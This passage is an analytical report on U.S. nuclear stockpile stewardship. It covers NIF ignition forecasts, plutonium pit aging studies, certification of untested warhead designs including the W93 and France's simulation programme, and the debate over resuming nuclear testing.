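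"Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning," a 2025 paper in *Science*, gives the highest figure, a 74% probability of ignition, according to Gizmodo. But Gizmodo also reports that later changes to the model's physics raised its predictions from 50% to 70%. If so, the forecast made before the shot was about 50%, and the 74% came from a later version of the model that may well be better but was run after the result was known.

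A single success is only weak evidence about whether 50% or 74% was the better estimate. Someone who trusted both equally beforehand should now favor 74% by odds of 74 to 50, or about 60% to 40%. The success is much stronger evidence against an estimate of 5%, because ignition was ten times as likely if the 50% estimate was right.

More shots of the same design would help show which forecast is better. Over twenty shots, the 50% forecast implies about 10 ignitions and the 74% forecast about 15. If people picked whichever forecast was closer to the result, they would still pick the wrong one by chance about one time in eight. Kustowski and colleagues say the facility carries out roughly ten full-scale experiments a year, so twenty shots would take about two years, and in practice the scientists keep changing the design.

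The energy forecast was a harder test than the yes-or-no question. The model produced a range with an estimated 50% chance of containing the result, and Spears says the measured energy fell near the top of that range. A useless model could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten. Humbird said of the first result that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." Kustowski and colleagues say later shots with the 2.05-megajoule design also supported the predictions, though they were assessing their own model.

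### Did simulation fail or succeed?

The first campaign is the strongest evidence that simulation failed. Scientists used the best programs available to choose targets and set a schedule, and the results fell short by a factor of hundreds. They learned which imperfections mattered most by firing the laser, measuring what went wrong and adding it to the simulation. Ignition took another ten years and required a more powerful laser.

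The case for simulation is that it got the basic physics right. Omar Hurricane, the physicist whose team resolved the old anomaly in the weapons tests, says that ignition arrived at about the temperatures, pressures and durations that theory had predicted. Scientists had underestimated how precisely they needed to control the laser and make the targets. He also says that the designs meant to give very high gains still have not worked as expected, and that all the breakthroughs came from less ambitious ones.

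Simulation also helped Livermore's scientists find the design that ignited. They ran simulations to decide how to use the laser's extra energy, and the machine-learning model then gave a reasonable estimate of their chances of ignition. Neither the original simulations nor four uneven shots could have done this alone. Simulation helped the scientists learn more from each experiment, though it failed to replace whole experiments.

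Miller considers ignition good evidence for stockpile stewardship, because both efforts combine simulation, better measurements and materials science to solve a very difficult problem. This is true, but unlike the weapons designers, the fusion scientists could test the whole system, find out that they were wrong and try again a few weeks or months later.

In 2012 Deeney said that the fusion failure raised no concern about the stockpile, because the laboratories could check their weapons simulations against many past nuclear tests. There were no past ignition shots to check the fusion simulations against. His distinction is reasonable as long as the weapons closely resemble tested ones, a condition Miller also set. Weapons designers also have a margin to work with, whereas the fusion experiments started short of the conditions needed for ignition.

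The next big extrapolation is a planned upgrade to the laser, which the government approved in April 2026, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade for Nuclear Stockpile* (2026). Brunton expects the laser's energy to reach 2.6 megajoules and the fusion energy to exceed 30 megajoules. That would be at least three and a half times the present fusion record, from about 25% more laser energy. With enough funding, the upgraded laser will start operating in 2032.

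## How long does plutonium last, and how would anyone know?

Livermore's fusion scientists checked their forecast by firing the laser a few days later. Nobody can check a forecast about 100-year-old plutonium that way, because no plutonium is that old yet. In 2024, the oldest naturally aged plutonium available for study was 65 years old, according to GAO.

The forecast matters because every American nuclear weapon has a plutonium core, called a pit. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made almost all of today's pits before it closed in 1989. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that Los Alamos made another 31 between 2007 and 2011. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) estimates that today's pits are roughly 37 to 48 years old. GAO points out that they are older than any pit was when it was tested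 underground.

### Why scientists expected trouble

When a plutonium atom undergoes radioactive decay, the fragments knock thousands of neighbouring atoms out of place. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012) explains that the average atom is displaced about once every ten years, so on average each atom in a 40-year-old pit has moved about four times. Roughly 90% of the displaced atoms slip back within a fraction of a second, a process called self-healing. The rest leave defects. Each decay also produces helium, which collects in tiny bubbles.

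Scientists could plan for slow changes, but they also feared a sudden one. Some other metals show little visible effect from radiation for a long time, then swell rapidly once the damage passes a threshold. A pit that did this would lose its shape, and measurements of younger metal might have given no warning.

The laboratories' initial aims were modest. In *An Overview of Plutonium Aging* (2003), Martz, Clark and colleagues set the goal of predicting safety and reliability to a minimum age of 45 to 60 years. They planned to measure new and old plutonium, model the difference, and decide how much change was acceptable. A pit's lifetime would end when some important property reached that limit.

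### Making old metal quickly

The laboratories looked for effects of age in data from the old nuclear tests, measured samples of plutonium, and ran simulations in which the metal's properties changed over time. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the JASON advisers' review of this work, found nothing in the test data to suggest harmful aging within a century. The advisers thought the laboratories had learned all they could about aging from those tests.

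For the study they finished in 2006, the laboratories took samples from pits between 15 and 44 years old. They also made artificially aged samples by mixing in types of plutonium that decay faster. The oldest of these had reached the equivalent of 65 years by the end of the study and 150 years by 2012, about eleven years after they were made.

Speeding up only the decay would give the wrong answer, because the metal also repairs itself. Suppose people walking across a lawn flatten 100 blades of grass a day, and each blade takes ten days to stand up again. About 1,000 blades are then flat at any time. To see ten years of wear in one year, a gardener sends ten times as many people across. They flatten 1,000 blades a day, but each blade still takes ten days to recover, so about 10,000 are flat at any time. The lawn looks ruined, although it could have withstood normal traffic indefinitely.

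For a fair test, the gardener would also have to make the grass recover ten times as fast. But if a fertiliser made it recover twenty times as fast, only 500 blades would be flat, and the lawn would look healthier than it would in reality. So an accelerated test can overstate or understate the damage, depending on which processes it speeds up and by how much.

Livermore's scientists kept their artificially aged samples warmer so that the self-healing would speed up as well. They checked the method by comparing these samples with naturally aged ones. The two changed in similar ways, although Hemley and colleagues described the similarities only as "qualitative."

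This comparison is possible only for ages that naturally aged samples have reached. In 2012 those samples were about 50 years old, so for the last 100 of the 150 years the scientists had to assume that accelerated aging would keep resembling natural aging. Faster decay also doesn't by itself speed up corrosion, which is a separate threat to old weapons.

Even the samples with the equivalent of 150 years of damage showed no sudden swelling, and the measurements implied that the metal would expand by only about a quarter of one percent in a century. Hemley and colleagues had also found theoretical reasons to think that this form of plutonium would not swell suddenly, which makes it less likely that artificial aging was the only reason the samples showed no sudden swelling.

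### What "at least 85 years" means

In November 2006 NNSA announced in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) that most pits for most weapons would last at least 85 years, and that other factors determined how long a whole weapon would last. Hemley and colleagues went further than the laboratories, concluding that most types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years and that the laboratories had clear ways to compensate for the others. The two figures are compatible because both are minimums, but even the 85-year estimate went twenty years beyond the oldest artificially aged samples in the study.

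Hemley and colleagues define a pit's minimum lifetime as the time until the margin shrinks, or the uncertainty grows, enough to make the two equal. A pit that reaches that age won't necessarily fail the following year. The climbing rope described earlier had a margin of 2 kilonewtons and an uncertainty of 1 when new. Suppose it loses about 0.02 kilonewtons of strength a year. The table shows how the rope's minimum lifetime depends on how accurately its owner knows that rate, if the errors simply add up.

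| Possible error in the yearly loss (kilonewtons) | Margin after *T* years | Uncertainty after *T* years | Lifetime (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 − 0.02*T* | 1 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 2 − 0.02*T* | 1 + 0.005*T* | 40 |
| 0.02 | 2 − 0.02*T* | 1 + 0.02*T* | 25 |

Research that reduced the error from 0.02 to 0.005 would add fifteen years to the rope's official lifetime.

Lifetimes are much harder to estimate for something that starts close to its limit. The rope would last ten years if its margin were 1.2 instead of 2 and the owner knew the yearly loss exactly. Raising the initial uncertainty from 1 to 1.1 would cut that to five. Hemley and colleagues warned that for weapons with low margins, lifetime estimates would depend on how errors were handled.

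### What the samples left out

When the scientists slowly pulled samples at ordinary temperature and pressure, they found that plutonium gets stronger and more brittle with age. Conditions in an exploding weapon are very different, and Hemley and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how relevant these measurements were to a weapon's performance. The laboratories had tried to estimate the effect cautiously, but had not yet allowed for effects in the opposite direction that might be larger.

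Los Alamos raised a similar objection in 2012, after the Los Alamos Study Group, a local campaign group, used Livermore's new results to argue against building a pit factory. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos Talking points* replied that Livermore had studied small samples of plutonium, not pits, and that inferring a pit's lifetime from a sample's "is an extrapolation." Los Alamos had a stake in the dispute, since the factory would have been on its site, but it was right that tests on samples alone can't establish how long a pit will last. Los Alamos agreed with the group that aging gave no reason to replace the pits in deployed weapons.

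In 2018 and 2019, two groups of advisers, the second of them JASON, told the NNSA that it was not giving research on plutonium aging enough priority. Congress had wanted a full study, but one summer was too short for that, so JASON wrote a brief letter, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to the Senate. JASON reported that experiments over the previous decade had shown changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. Assessments still showed no impending problem, but JASON warned that the simulations behind them might be "out of their domain of validity" for aged pits. It urged the government to start making pits again "as expeditiously as possible."

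The NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021, and JASON reviewed the first half in *Plutonium Aging* (2026). Only the executive summary is public. It says the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far "do not call into question present weapons performance." It gives no new lifetime estimates. JASON expects updated assessments for each type of weapon by the 2030 budget year, if the research gets enough money and priority.

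Those assessments will probably lack some of the most relevant data. JASON wants the NNSA to use its new underground X-ray machines to study how aged plutonium behaves in subcritical experiments, but the main machine is not due until 2033. JASON also cautioned against relying on statistical analyses of old data collected for purposes other than studying aging.

### Does the country need new pits?

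The NNSA and its critics draw opposite conclusions from these studies. Congress has legally required the agency to be able to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030. The agency plans to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. NNSA's *Plutonium Pit Production Draft Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) examines the effects of making a total of 80 to 205 pits a year at the two sites, and a decision is due in early 2027. In a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group republished, the agency says it needs more capacity partly "to mitigate risks associated with plutonium aging."

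Its best argument is that a country that waited until pits were clearly failing might need more than a decade to build a factory and many more years to replace the pits. JASON's 2019 letter said that even if everything went well, some pits would be 80 years old by the time the United States had rebuilt its facilities and expertise.

Suppose the government wanted to replace 4,000 pits, oldest first, starting in 2035, when the South Carolina plant might be ready. At 80 a year it would finish in 2085, when the last Rocky Flats pits would be 96 years old. At 205 a year it would finish around 2055, before any pit reached 70. Replacing 80 a year is too slow if pits last only 85 years, but if they last more than 100, it is fast enough and could probably start later. The existing evidence doesn't settle which is true for every type of pit.

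Critics reply that the studies have repeatedly failed to find an urgent problem. In *Plutonium Pit Production*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Spaulding (2025) argues that existing pits are reliable and that the country has thousands of spares. In the foreword, the physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel write that staff who examined old pits during refurbishment found the plutonium "pristine." They also complain that the NNSA has published no updated overview of aging despite repeated requests from Congress, which leaves room for worst-case assumptions.

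Spaulding and Asplund accept that JASON recommended restoring the ability to make pits. But they note that its latest summary lacks the urgency of the 2019 letter and says only that new production "may be needed" to deal with future problems. They see nothing in it that requires 80 pits a year, much less 205. They believe the rush is really meant to build new warheads, and that this would endanger workers and encourage an arms race. They also suggest that the 2019 letter was partly a rebuke to Los Alamos for neglecting research on aging. That is true, but the letter also explicitly recommended production as protection against the risks of aging.

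The spare pits can replace a pit that has a manufacturing defect, but most of them are also decades old, so they offer little protection if age turns out to be the problem. Los Alamos also said in 2012 that some of the spares were hard to adapt to modern safety standards.

The research would cost far less than pit production. GAO puts the ten-year research plan at about $1 billion, not counting new facilities. The NNSA's working estimate for the South Carolina plant alone is $25 billion, which it calls a "budgetary placeholder." The agency expects to finish the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035. In *NNSA Delays Urgent Research on Plutonium Pit Aging*, Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that opposes the expansion, puts the whole production programme at about $60 billion and accuses the agency of holding up research that could show whether the programme is necessary.

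Evidence about aging has affected such decisions before. In 2006, Congress cancelled a proposed factory that would have made 125 to 450 pits a year, according to Arms Control Today. In 2012 Pat Allen, who led Livermore's aging study, said the results could save the country "tens of billions of dollars" in the near term by removing the immediate need for a large factory. He still wanted to keep some ability to make pits in case of an unexpected problem.

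Allen's position still fits the evidence well. Three JASON reviews in twenty years have found no near-term danger, so aging is a poor reason to relax standards or to choose the highest production rate before the new assessments arrive. But a factory takes so long to build that having no production would be a serious gamble on measurements of small samples.

New pits would bring their own uncertainties. Most of the plutonium in the aging studies came from Rocky Flats, and a modern factory would probably use a different manufacturing process. Livermore noted in 2012 that scientists might therefore have to start a new series of studies to find out whether the new pits age as well as the old ones.

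## Can simulation certify a design that was never tested?

A pit from a modern factory would differ slightly from the ones the United States exploded in its tests, and a new warhead could differ much more. Tested and untested weapons are not sharply divided, because most of the test archive describes devices that never entered service. In an earlier review, the National Academies found that only a small fraction of the tested warhead designs were identical to those in the stockpile. Whether simulation can certify a new weapon therefore depends on how far it departs from the nearest tested designs.

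### How close is close enough?

Refurbished weapons are the closest thing to an untested design. Workers replace worn-out parts and keep the nuclear part as near as possible to the original. Miller writes that refurbishment has so far produced weapons no more "new" than a restored Chevrolet from the 1980s.

Even so, a refurbished weapon is not an exact copy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009) traces a long argument over whether exact copies are possible. In 1978, three weapons scientists told President Carter that the country could keep making the same parts. If safety rules banned a hazardous material, they wrote, the few workers involved could wear plastic suits. Livermore told Congress in 1987 that exact replication was impossible because batches of material vary, suppliers close, and nobody had ever written down every detail that might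 matter. This was almost certainly in the report from that October whose lead author was Miller.

New designs are harder to certify. Suppose a company has tested two ladders. The 3-metre one held 300 kilograms before it broke, and the 5-metre one held 180. Two simple formulas match both tests exactly. In one, a ladder loses 60 kilograms of strength with every extra metre. In the other, its strength in kilograms is 900 divided by its length in metres.

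| Length (metres) | Measured strength (kilograms) | Straight-line formula | Division formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | not tested | 240 | 225 |
| 5 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 7 | not tested | 60 | 129 |

For a 4-metre ladder, it hardly matters which formula is right. If longer ladders are always weaker, the company doesn't even need a formula to know that the ladder's strength is between 180 and 300. For a 7-metre ladder, one formula gives more than twice the strength of the other, and the company can't tell from the tests which is right.

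Now suppose the 4-metre ladder folds in the middle. Its length is within the tested range, but neither tested ladder had a hinge. Someone who understands ladders has to judge whether the folding ladder is more like the tested ones than a rigid 5.5-metre ladder is.

The National Academies committee that reviewed the laboratories' methods in 2009 had the same difficulty with warheads. Its report, *QMU and the RRW Program*, concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without nuclear tests if it was "close" enough to tested ones. The committee strongly preferred designs that lay between two successful tests to designs that lay beyond them. But the laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness, and the committee said it couldn't offer a credible one. It added that the direction of a change matters as well as its size, because a small step towards a sharp drop in performance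 can be worse than a large step away from one.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the mid-2000s the NNSA proposed to make its weapons easier to certify by moving further from the tested designs. It feared that small changes would accumulate in refurbished warheads and make them less like the ones that had been tested. The old designs left little room for such changes. "We designed these systems very close to performance cliffs," said Linton Brooks, who then ran the agency. Its proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead would give up some qualities that had mattered in the Cold War in exchange for larger margins.

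The climbing rope from earlier shows why this could work. The rope has to hold 8 kilonewtons and should hold 10, give or take 1, so its margin is 2 and M/U is 2. A thicker rope of a new type should hold 14, but nobody has tested it, so the owner doubles the uncertainty to 2. Its margin is 6 and its M/U is 3, higher than the familiar rope's. The argument depends on whether doubling the uncertainty covers everything unfamiliar about the new rope.

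Thomas D'Agostino, then in charge of the NNSA's weapons programmes, told reporters that the main nuclear parts had been tested or belonged to a tested family, and that the extra margin made it very unlikely that a test would be needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Test a (New) Nuclear Bomb*.

Congress asked the JASON advisers to check whether the country could design, certify and deploy a new warhead without a nuclear test. JASON replied in 2007 that "certification is not yet assured," as Arms Control Today reported. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007), JASON called for new experiments, better computational tools and a better understanding of how their results relate to the old test data. The NNSA announced that the review supported its scientific approach. That is a generous reading. JASON had not called certification impossible,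 but it had found that the plan didn't yet show how to do it.

The National Academies committee also found the plan thin. The NNSA had scheduled a minimal set of non-nuclear experiments and assumed that they would probably succeed, which left little room to investigate unexpected results. The committee suggested adding an experiment designed to fail and checking whether it failed as predicted. This is a demanding test because a program tuned to reproduce successes may not predict a failure correctly.

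The committee wanted the important M/U ratios above about 3. But it warned that raising one margin can lower another, and that new features, including safety features, can add ways to fail. It also asked for stronger review by people outside the project who could run their own programs, such as retired designers and perhaps British experts.

These scientific doubts were only one reason the programme stopped. The House of Representatives voted in June 2007 to remove the programme's funding, about three months before the NNSA sent JASON's review to Congress. The House wanted the government to reassess its nuclear strategy first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work*. Critics also pointed out that the military had not asked for new weapons. They doubted the promised savings and thought deploying an untested warhead might eventually make testing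 more likely. The finding in 2006 that most pits would last at least 85 years had already weakened the case for replacing old warheads soon.

The NNSA had asked for $88.8 million for 2008, up from about $36 million the year before, but received nothing for 2008 or 2009. The new administration cancelled the programme in its 2010 budget.

Later in 2009 JASON examined the fear behind the programme and found "no evidence" that accumulated changes had increased the risk to certification of deployed warheads. Kristensen and Oelrich, who wrote about the study for the Federation of American Scientists, called it an unambiguous rejection of the case for replacement. The finding removed the most urgent argument for replacement, but it concerned the weapons of 2009, and the laboratories have continued to make changes since.

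### The W93 and other current warheads

The United States has since returned to designing warheads. The government's 2022 review of nuclear policy said that a strategy of partial refurbishment "no longer serves our interests." By 2024 the NNSA was running seven warhead programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of these programmes stay close to old designs. The NNSA has finished upgrading the W88, a submarine warhead in service since the Cold War. NNSA (2026) reports that by September 2026 it had made one of the main components for the last of its B61-13 bombs, seven months ahead of schedule.

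The W93, another submarine warhead, goes further. In 2020 the government announced a programme to develop it as the first new American warhead since the late 1980s. Physics Today's *Take your pick* (2020) reported that the W93 would not be entirely new, because it would use the nuclear explosive package from an existing weapon. Officials have usually made a looser claim. NNSA (2023) stated that all the key nuclear components would be "based on" deployed or previously tested designs, and that the W93 "will not require additional nuclear testing to certify." The Washington Times (2024) reported that the energy secretary and the head of the NNSA repeated this assurance to Congress in April 2024.

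A design "based on" a tested one could be a copy of it or only distantly related to it. Miller, writing in 2025 about the programme in general, says the laboratories are just beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones but stay within a well-tested "design space." He concedes that such a design could be considered new, and he expects the questions about it to be harder than those about an aging part but easier than those about an untested concept.

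While it was still comparing design options for the W93, the NNSA promised that the warhead would not need a nuclear test. The promise required the designers to stay close enough to past tests to keep it, and could not have been a finding about the finished warhead. This is a sensible way to work without tests, but outsiders can learn little from the promise about how confident the laboratories will be in the final design.

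That confidence will depend partly on new experiments. Scorpius, an X-ray machine in Nevada, is due in January 2033, and the NNSA expects the first W93 warhead in the early to mid-2030s. Leone (2024) reported in *Late delivery of new underground testing lab might not affect design* that Los Alamos officials said in February 2024 that an earlier three-year delay to the machine would not necessarily affect the warhead's design. He noted that one of them had sounded slightly less sure the year before. Even if Scorpius meets its current date and the first warhead arrives as late as 2036, scientists will have only about three years to learn from the machine.

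The Navy's side of the programme entered engineering and manufacturing development in 2026, according to Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026).

Simulation has also changed the schedule of another warhead, the W87-1. Delays to the missile that will carry it have held up its flight tests. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, writes in the CGSR collection that simulations, ground trials and substitute flights will let the laboratories postpone full-scale flight tests by several years without delaying the warhead. The engineers still plan to fly the whole system, which should eventually reveal any mistake in their simulations, but they will have no such check on the nuclear part.

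In March 2026 the nominee to command US nuclear forces told senators that he saw no need for nuclear testing. The same week Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, did not rule out full-scale underground tests, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). DiNanno was discussing President Trump's October 2025 testing order and did not say that any particular warhead needed a test.

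### France tested a design it could simulate

France has gone further than the United States in putting new warheads into service without exploding them. It used its last tests to prepare to replace testing, while the United States looked for a substitute only after it had stopped testing.

France's preparation began in 1991, according to *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016), a history by the French atomic energy commission (CEA). The commission's military division, which designs the warheads, expected limits on testing and started work on "robust" designs. These suited its simulations because they would be relatively insensitive to small variations in manufacture and to physics that scientists could not yet calculate well.

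President François Mitterrand suspended testing in 1992. In 1994 he told defence officials and industrialists that he wanted a complete simulation, so that France could develop the weapons it would need around 2010 without new tests. Roger Baleras, the head of the military division, still obtained agreement to try the robust principle in real explosions and to run heavily instrumented physics experiments. President Jacques Chirac then ordered a final campaign. It comprised six tests, according to Energethique's note on the simulation programme, and ran from September 1995 to January 1996. France later dismantled its Pacific test site.

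Over the next twenty years the division produced three increasingly accurate versions of its weapons simulation. Each version was a set of programs with approved data and rules for using them. The scientists used these to design and certify two new warheads, one for aircraft and one for submarines. François Geleznikoff, then the division's director, told parliament that France had renewed both warheads without a new nuclear test (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. François Geleznikoff, directeur des applications militaires du CEA*, 2018). He said the end of testing had required robust designs that the division could certify by simulation.

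The air-launched warhead entered service in 2009, according to Sénat's *La nécessaire modernisation de la dissuasion nucléaire* (2017). That was almost exactly the date Mitterrand had set. The military had received all of the submarine warheads by mid-2018, according to testimony at a later Assemblée nationale hearing. A successor, the TNO-2, entered service with a new missile on 24 October 2025. Naval News' *France's M51.3 Submarine Launched Ballistic Missile enters operational service* (2025) reports that France designed and certified the warhead through the simulation programme. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal, according to Ministère des Armées (2026), so the country will probably rely on such warheads even more.

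These warheads have never been tested as finished weapons, but the robust principle behind them was tested in a nuclear explosion. Public sources don't show how much the designers changed after 1996, or how far the TNO-2 departs from its predecessor. The French example therefore supports designing near a tested principle with generous tolerance for error, but offers much less support for certifying a new principle by calculation.

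The CEA checks its simulations against laboratory experiments and old test results. Each laboratory experiment checks part of the physics, and the CEA calls the test results "irreplaceable" because only they check everything at once. It also considers training experts the main difficulty for a country without tests. French designers used to have to conduct several successful explosions before they could vouch for a weapon. Apprentices now learn from experienced engineers and try to predict the results of laboratory experiments.

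France and the United States also treat old warheads differently. Geleznikoff said that after more than 20 years a warhead's materials have changed so much that his division can no longer guarantee its safety or performance, so France replaces it. The United States has kept warheads for much longer and studied how they age. France accepts the uncertainty of a new design to avoid the uncertainty of aging materials, while the United States has mostly done the opposite.

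French officials also say that simulation is cheaper. The programme cost about €7 billion over twenty years, or €350 million a year. Citing an evaluation from 2000, Geleznikoff told parliament that the programme had cut the cost of certifying weapons by 60% compared with the testing era. But France got its first large weapons supercomputer in 2001 and began experiments on its giant laser in 2014, so the 60% figure must have been partly a forecast.

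The French record shows that a government will rely on warheads it has never exploded for its deterrent, that its experts will certify them, and that a laboratory can design and produce them on schedule. It is not evidence that the warheads would work as predicted. According to the Sénat's report, test firings help make the missiles that carry the warheads credible, whereas the credibility of the nuclear weapons has rested on the simulation programme since 1996.

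### Shared facilities and smaller archives

Britain shares much of its evidence with France and the United States. Under a 2010 treaty, Britain and France agreed to share Epure, a French X-ray facility for studying how weapons materials behave before a nuclear explosion would begin. It has operated since 2014. The CEA says a joint analysis found the two countries' technical needs and schedules very similar. Britain is also developing a submarine warhead in parallel with the US W93. US defence officials said in 2020 that the W93 could contribute technology to the British warhead, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 07*.

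Collaboration among Britain, France and the United States saves money and gives each country more experts who can find mistakes. But it also makes agreement between them less reassuring. If British and American scientists rely on similar technology, or British and French scientists on the same machine, they may share an error. French scientists have also used Los Alamos's neutron facility to check some of their basic physics.

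China has more reason to worry about gaps in its records. It conducted 45 known tests, compared with 210 by France and more than 1,000 by the United States. More tests give designers more known points to work between, but the count is a crude measure. The National Academies committee noted that only a small part of the American archive bears directly on any one warhead, and a few well-measured tests of the right design may be worth more than hundreds of others. Outsiders can't judge how well the Chinese records cover China's present weapons. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that the United States alleges China is secretly adding to those records, but public evidence has not settled whether it is.

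### The evidence from first tests

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 was of a type it had never exploded before. The National Academies committee cited this case as evidence that experts can sometimes certify a new design without a nuclear test. It added that designers at the time could predict a bomb's force to within a factor of two, which was remarkable without test data but would be unacceptable today. It is also hard to judge from one success how often such predictions fail.

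The archive contains much more evidence of this kind. Each time the laboratories first exploded a new design, they checked a prediction about something nobody had tested. Miller's B77 failed that check. The JASON advisers guessed that about 2% of American tests had surprised the designers, but that figure covers both cautious and bold changes. The surprises would be little reason to doubt the W93 if nearly all of them came from bold designs, but if many came from designs that had seemed close to tested ones, the laboratories' judgment of what is close would be unreliable.

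The National Academies committee similarly recommended that the laboratories check their definition of "close enough" against past anomalies and the changes that fixed them. They could do this without another explosion, although most of the details would have to stay secret.

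## Why do some experts still want to test again?

The best-known catalogue of problems with American nuclear weapons is a report that Livermore sent to Congress in October 1987. George Miller and two colleagues wrote it to show that the country still needed nuclear tests. They reported that a third of the weapons fielded after 1958 had later needed tests to resolve problems, and that at one time "a large fraction" of the warheads on the navy's Polaris missiles would have been duds.

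Miller's opponents now quote those passages against him. *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (Trachtenberg, 2026) collects the speeches from a December 2025 symposium. One speaker, Mark Schneider, the analyst who wants to resume testing, took much of his evidence from the 1987 report.

### From "not yet" to "never"

Many of the failures date from the first pause in testing, between 1958 and 1961. Schneider says four designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only more nuclear tests could resolve.

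Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, reviewed the same history for members of Congress in 1987 and came to the opposite conclusion. He argued that the weapons had failed because they went into service before anyone had tested them properly. The weapons of 1987 had been through much more testing, and he thought the country could keep them reliable, and even remake them, without any more nuclear tests.

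Kidder's distinction is a good one. A car maker that finds faulty brakes in the first year of a new model learns that it released the model too early, but learns very little about whether a model that has been on the road for twenty years has a hidden design fault. The old model will still wear out, so the argument depends on somebody noticing worn parts and replacing them correctly. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* likewise concluded that countries could maintain their weapons for at least several decades by inspecting, analysing and remaking them.

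Miller has since moved close to Kidder's position. In his 2025 paper, Miller writes that much of the 1987 evidence concerns early problems that are "extremely unlikely" to matter today. He now values the old failures mainly as data for checking simulations.

In 1999, Scowcroft, Kissinger and Deutch objected that stewardship was too new to judge. A longer record could answer that objection, and the programme now has one of more than thirty years. Schneider makes the stronger claim that stewardship is "a seriously flawed concept," which no record could answer, however long.

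A few scientists have argued something similar. A commentary reposted by Strategic Study India (2018) quotes a scientific paper as saying that the laboratories' responsibility for the weapons "cannot adequately be met" within stewardship. The paper's reason is that tests of new weapons produced data on their performance, and almost no comparable data exist for the weapons in their present state. Schneider makes a related claim, that nobody can demonstrate an ability to predict the performance of aged weapons without testing them. Miller replies that the programme makes such predictions "on a regular basis." That doesn't really answer the objection, because making predictions regularly doesn't show whether they are right. But only nuclear explosions could meet Schneider's standard, and even those would demonstrate the ability only for the weapons that were exploded.

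### Schneider's case and Miller's reply

Schneider set out his argument in September 2025 in *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*, and Miller answered it two months later.

Schneider mainly objects that nobody tests the finished weapons. He compares stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without ever flying them. Miller answers in a footnote that almost all modern aeroplanes fly as designed the first time. This shows how good engineering calculations have become, but the example is awkward for Miller because manufacturers still fly a new aeroplane many times before selling it. His better answer is that current weapons are refurbished versions of types the country did test.

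In *The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, Peters (2026) argues that the stockpile's age is a reason to test. He compares it to a 1980 Cadillac that has sat in a garage for decades, with new tyres and a new battery but 45-year-old fuel. He says anyone planning to drive that car across the country would take it round town first.

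A test drive shows that the owner's car works and leaves it intact, whereas a nuclear test destroys the weapon. A closer comparison would be a family that owns forty of these Cadillacs and wrecks one to learn about the other thirty-nine. The family could also send some of the old fuel to a laboratory, roughly as scientists have done with plutonium. The laboratory could measure how the fuel had changed but would be less sure how the engine would run on it. Peters has a point about what the experiments leave out, but he goes too far when he says that none of this can substitute for an explosion. That depends on how much the fuel has changed and how sensitive the engine is to the change.

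Schneider's second charge is that "vested interests have developed at the labs" and that certification has become "a quasi-political exercise." Miller responds by describing the annual assessment, which involves a rival laboratory, red teams and a separate panel for the military. But Schneider is complaining about motives, and nearly everyone involved in the assessment belongs to the same profession.

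Another symposium speaker, Franklin Miller, unexpectedly helped Schneider's case. Miller, a senior Pentagon official in the 1990s, said the laboratory directors had supported a treaty that allowed very small nuclear tests. According to him, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then threatened them with massive budget cuts unless they backed a complete ban, and "they caved." Miller had proposed allowing the small tests himself and lost the argument. If his account is accurate, budget pressure has changed the directors' technical advice at least once.

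But the laboratories' incentives have changed. In 1987, when testing was a large part of Livermore's work, its scientists told Congress testing was essential. Now that stewardship funds the laboratories, their leaders say stewardship is enough. Both opinions may have been sincere and even correct. Outsiders should probably give the laboratories' general conclusions less weight than the specific evidence behind them, but outsiders can't see most of that evidence.

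The third dispute is about cost. Schneider compares the cost of a few tests to a year's spending on the Livermore laser, while Miller priced a full Cold War programme. A 2003 Sandia study provides a better figure for a single test, $132 million to $146 million in today's money, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*.

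At that price, the laser's $400 million a year would buy about three tests, so Schneider is right that a few tests are affordable if the old estimate still holds. But three tests would provide very little evidence about reliability. By the arithmetic of the airbag example, three successes in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 63%. The best reason to explode three weapons would be the chance of exposing a gross mistake that nobody had thought to look for.

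Miller also worries that testing would take money and people from the experiments that the laboratories already run. Thomas Scheber, another former Pentagon official at the symposium, objects that laboratory directors always assume this when they testify against testing. Congress could instead set up a separate fund for test preparations. That would protect the experiments' funding, but the same few specialists would presumably still have to work on both the tests and the experiments.

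### Specific technical reasons

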